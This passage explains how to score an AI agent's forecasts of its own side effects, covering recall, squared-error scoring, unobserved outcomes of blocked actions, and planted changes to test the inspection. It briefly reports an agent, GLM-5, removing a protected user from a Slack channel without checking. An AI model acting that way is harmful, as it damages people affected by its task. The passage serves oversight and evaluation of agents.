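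Other effects appear after the comparison. The new index makes every later order slightly slower to save, which may matter only during a holiday sale. A second comparison after a week and another after a month would catch some of these, although many other changes will have accumulated by then. For logs that an auditor might need, it makes more sense to set a review date as soon as the agent deletes them.

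Records also show little about how people reacted. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, GLM-5 removed a protected user from a Slack channel without checking whether that person was on leave. The database shows one fewer member, but not that the person might return from leave and think they have lost their job. Whoever checks the run may have to ask the people affected directly, so the inventory should identify them.

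### Using the findings to score forecasts

Before the run, the shop should save each forecast with its probability, its time limit and a definition of what would count as the effect happening. Otherwise it's too easy to decide afterwards that a vague warning was right.

The agent warned that the index build might slow the website and that a failed build would leave an incomplete index. If the website's log shows a slowdown, there were four harmful effects, including the three unwanted changes in the table. The agent named two of the four, so its recall is 50%.

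Probabilities need a different score. A common one is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the effect happened and 0 if it didn't. If the agent gave the first build a 10% chance of failing and it failed, the error is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. A forecast of 40% would have had an error of 0.36. Unlikely things do happen, so one failure doesn't show that 10% was a bad estimate. The shop should average the errors over many runs.

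OpenAI has tried something similar with forecasts of what its models will write. To predict how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break content rules, it took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and counted the violations automatically. It tested the method by simulating GPT-5.5 the same way and comparing the results with the real conversations. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2. But OpenAI couldn't fairly score the forecasts it had published before GPT-5.5's release, because it had since changed the method. A company that improves its forecasting method should keep the old version running long enough to score the forecasts it has already made.

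Scores can also mislead because a blocked action has no result. If a guardrail stops every build it flags as risky, the shop never learns which ones would have been harmless. The shop can check by running a random sample of the blocked actions on a copy, leaving out any whose effects could reach beyond the copy.

The inspection also needs testing, because recall counts only the effects that somebody found. The effects people don't think to record are often ones they didn't think to forecast either. The shop can adapt Abrich's method by having a colleague secretly make ten harmless changes during a run, such as adding an unused setting or an empty file. If the comparison finds only seven, it is probably missing real side effects as well, and the forecasts' scores are probably too high.
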